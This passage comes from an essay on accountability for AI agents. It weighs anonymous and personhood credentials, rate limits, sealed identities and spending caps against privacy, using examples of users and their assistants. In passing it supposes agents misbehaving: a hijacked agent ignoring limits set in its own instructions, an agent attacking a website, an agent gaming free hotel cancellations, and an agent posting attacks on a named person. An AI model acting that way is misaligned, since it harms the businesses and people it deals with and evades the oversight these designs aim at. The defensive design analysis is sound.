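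- **PACT**, or Private Access Control Tokens, is a plan to bring such credentials to the whole web. The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* names Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify as the companies behind it. It wasn't live at the end of July, as Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet*, reported, and Mozilla says that it still needs a rigorous security analysis.

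PACT could help people like Idris. An organisation that already has a relationship with him, such as his phone company or VPN provider, would give his browser anonymous tokens. A website he has never visited could exchange one for a credential with an allowance, without learning which of the organisations it trusts had vouched for him. His agent could carry that credential, and if the agent misbehaved, it would use up his own allowance. He wouldn't need a deployer. Because the website can't tell who vouched for him, it has to give every newcomer the same allowance, in practice one low enough to suit people vouched for by the least careful organisation on its list.

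### One allowance per person

A rate limit applies to each credential, so someone who opens 500 accounts gets 500 allowances. A personhood credential is meant to prevent this. An issuer checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials, perhaps using a passport or a face scan. The credential then lets the applicant prove this to others without revealing who they are.

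Hanna could lend her credential to her AI assistant by signing a narrower permission, for example to phone restaurants until Sunday. The assistant would prove to the telephone service that some credential holder had signed that permission. Hanna's agents would all have to share one allowance, because if each permission came with its own ten daily calls, she could start 500 agents and make 5,000 calls a day.

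Rescorla and Barnes describe a mechanism that would help enforce this, although they designed it for bots' credentials, not people's. When an agent first asks a website for access, the agent computes a number from its credential, the website's name and the current time window. If it asks again in the same window, it produces the same number and the website refuses the request. Combined with ACT, this would allow a temporary ban. A website that caught an agent attacking it could keep the agent's credit, and the agent couldn't get more until the next window. With a 30-day window, an agent caught on the third day would be banned for 27 days, and the website would never learn whose agent it was.

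A personhood credential has serious drawbacks. Everyone has to pass the check, including people without a passport, and some holders will sell or lend their credentials to scammers. If the issuer keeps no link between the credential and the person, no court can find someone whose agent steals £20,000. China's system issues a similar credential, but its two agencies keep a way to find the holder.

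### What a service gives up

If a service can't link an agent's actions to one another, it can't ban a repeat offender by itself. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that their design doesn't support lists of banned bots or audits of a particular bot's behaviour, though it does let a website limit each bot's requests and admit only bots that meet a condition.

The credential is designed not to distinguish between agents that the same organisation has vouched for, to make it harder for websites to discriminate against individual bots. If Comet had used such a credential, Amazon could not have used it to tell Comet apart from the others. Amazon could still have refused every agent the organisation vouched for, or recognised Comet in other ways.

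The service loses more if it notices the harm late. If an agent floods a website with malformed requests, the website can detect this within seconds and keep the agent's credit. But if a guest's assistant books a room on Monday and nobody turns up on Friday, the assistant has already exchanged Monday's credential for a new one, and the hotel can't tell which new credential belongs to that assistant. With a pairwise pseudonym, the hotel could refuse the assistant's next booking.

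Slow attacks are hard to detect too. A thief who tries one stolen password per visit looks like a customer who made a typing mistake. ACT's hidden balance can stop some of these attacks. Suppose an agent starts with 100 credits and each failed login deducts 20. A customer who mistypes once still has 80 credits, while the thief runs out after five failed attempts. The website never has to link the five failures, but it must decide in advance which behaviour is suspicious.

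The organisation that vouched for the agent knows its own customers, but it can't ban the abusive ones because the website can't tell it who they are. Mozilla proposes using encrypted reports that reveal only totals, so that websites at least learn what share of abuse comes through each organisation. A website might then find that one phone company has vouched for 500 abusive customers out of 100,000. It would have to either tolerate the abuse or block all of the company's customers, including the 99,500 honest ones.

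Palakodety describes a way to ban people who use many identifiers. Each person registers a single code that stands for all their identifiers, and a coordinator publishes a list of blocked codes. At each visit, the person proves that their identifier belongs to a registered code that isn't on the list, without revealing the code. Blocking one code would therefore shut out all of that person's identifiers. But the hotel doesn't learn from the proof which code to block, so somebody else would have to link the identifier to its code before the hotel could get anyone banned.

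### What no credential can hide

An agent often has to give details that identify its user to do its job. Say Hanna's assistant makes two calls with unlinkable tags. It books dental check-ups for two children, giving their surname and address, and then arranges a boiler repair at the same address. If the dentist and the repair company use the same scheduling software, its provider can match the two bookings without using the tags. No identity system can prevent this, because the assistant can't make the bookings without giving those details.

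Network addresses can also undo the protection. Rescorla and Barnes note that websites may still recognise bots by their IP addresses or technical fingerprints. This matters more for Idris, whose agent uses his home connection, than for Hanna, whose assistant shares its deployer's servers with many other customers.

An anonymous credential hides its holder only among people with credentials from the same issuer. If the issuer has 30 customers, the holder is one of at most 30 people. A dishonest issuer could shrink the group to one by signing each customer's credential with a different key. Public records of the keys would help expose this, because customers could check that they all had the same one.

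### Who should be able to open a sealed name?

A victim of serious harm may need the name of the agent's user, even if nobody should see it before the harm occurs. He et al. compare three ways to keep the name hidden until then: the user decides whether to reveal it, state bodies hold it, or several parties must unlock it together using cryptography.

With the European Union's digital identity wallet, people keep their own credentials and choose what to show. This protects them well against an overreaching state. But someone whose agent has just committed fraud will choose to show nothing, and the scheme has no built-in way for a court to get the name without that person's cooperation. A hotel could take a refundable deposit, so that a user who refuses to come forward at least loses the deposit.

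In the Chinese design, two agencies hold the user's name, so a trace doesn't depend on the user's cooperation. Companies can't see the name even if the user is willing to show it, which protects people who would click "agree" without reading. A government that can compel both agencies can still uncover any name, but He and colleagues argue that using two agencies at least leaves a record at each, while a purely cryptographic scheme might leave none.

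The cryptographic option splits the key among several holders, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to use it. Suppose a court, a privacy regulator, a consumer group, a bar association and a university each hold a share, and any three together can reveal a name. If each has a 10% chance of giving in to an improper demand, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least three give in is about 0.9%. Requiring all five would reduce it to 0.001%. But if each holder is unreachable 10% of the time, a proper request that needs all five would succeed only 59% of the time, compared with 99% if it needs any three.

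He and colleagues object that this option would require institutions across a whole country to manage, replace and recover keys, and that a missing holder could block a legitimate trace. They also expect that the state would appoint the holders anyway. In that case the 10% chances wouldn't be independent, because one government could pressure all five holders at once.

In the paper, the choice between the designs depends on whether people who use agents have more to fear from private firms or from the state. If firms are the greater threat and courts really restrain the authorities, the state should hold the names. If the state is the greater threat, users should keep control. The choice can also depend on how serious the legal consequences of the agents' actions are.

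The question is useful, but neither answer leads to the cryptographic design, which suits people who have reason to fear both. A single answer for each country also overlooks how the threat varies by person and by errand. Hanna may worry most about advertisers when her assistant shops for shoes, and about the government when it books her a coach to a protest. A country could let people choose between several kinds of sealed credential, as long as services accepted all of them.

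### Limits that need no identity

Services can often reduce the harm an agent does without knowing anything about its user. They can cap spending, ask for fresh confirmation or reverse actions, though each method has a weak point.

A spending cap works best if the bank or card network enforces it, because a hijacked agent might ignore a limit in its own instructions. Hanna can lose at most roughly the daily cap multiplied by the number of days before she notices. If the cap is £100 a day and she checks her statement weekly, that is £700. An instant alert for each payment might reduce it to £100, which is probably a bigger improvement than any ID would bring.

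A request for fresh confirmation should show Hanna the payee and the amount, not the agent's summary. If she gets twenty requests a day, she will start approving them without reading, so she should get them only for unusual actions, such as a first payment to a new payee.

If a payment or booking can be reversed, people have time to notice a mistake. A bank could hold a large transfer to a new payee for 24 hours, and a hotel could allow free cancellation until the day before. The hold is a nuisance when the payment is urgent. An agent might also abuse free cancellation by booking rooms at five hotels and canceling four. A small deposit that the guest loses after a certain time would discourage this.

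These limits mostly protect the agent's own user and the business it deals with, and do much less for a stranger like Scott Shambaugh. A platform could hold an agent's posts about a named person until a human approves them, but the operator might approve an attack, and nobody can fully take back a post that thousands of people have read.

### Matching the design to the job

No single ID suits both a train ticket and 5,000 phone calls.

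| Job | What the agent should show | Limits on the action | Who can find the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a £58 train ticket | The deployer's signature and a string for this errand | A spending cap and a refund period | Her bank or the deployer |
| Transferring £20,000 | Proof to her bank that she approved this payee and amount | Fresh confirmation and a delay for a new payee | Her bank |
| Booking a table by phone | An AI notice, a name for the booking and a number to call back | A deposit for large groups | The deployer, after a complaint |
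| Phoning thousands of strangers | The name of a registered organisation | A daily limit and a quick way to opt out | The telephone service |

For the ticket, the deployer's signature and the errand's string are enough to report a faulty agent. A consumer identifier that recognises Hanna across shops would add little except a way to track her.

Anonymity towards the bank serves no purpose for the large transfer, since the bank already knows Hanna. The greater danger is that the money goes to the wrong person, so her approval should cover the payee's account as well as the amount. The bank should also check that the account belongs to the builder she thinks she is paying. The builder doesn't need to know which assistant sent the money.

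When an agent calls restaurants, a separate callback number for each one works as a pairwise pseudonym, and whoever answers can use it without special software.

Mass outreach is the hardest case, because the harm comes from the number of calls. The telephone service could accept anonymous credentials for up to ten calls a day and require a registered name above that. Hanna's assistant would almost never reach the limit, while a company that wants to phone 5,000 people would have to register its name. A scammer could still spread 5,000 calls over 500 bought or borrowed credentials, so the service would also have to watch for the same message going out under many of them.

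The rule would also apply to a tenants' group that wants to phone 300 neighbours about a landlord who might evict the organisers. Such groups could register with a sealed name, which a court would unseal only after someone showed evidence of a crime or a serious wrong. The landlord could still complain about the calls, but a complaint alone wouldn't get him the organisers' names.
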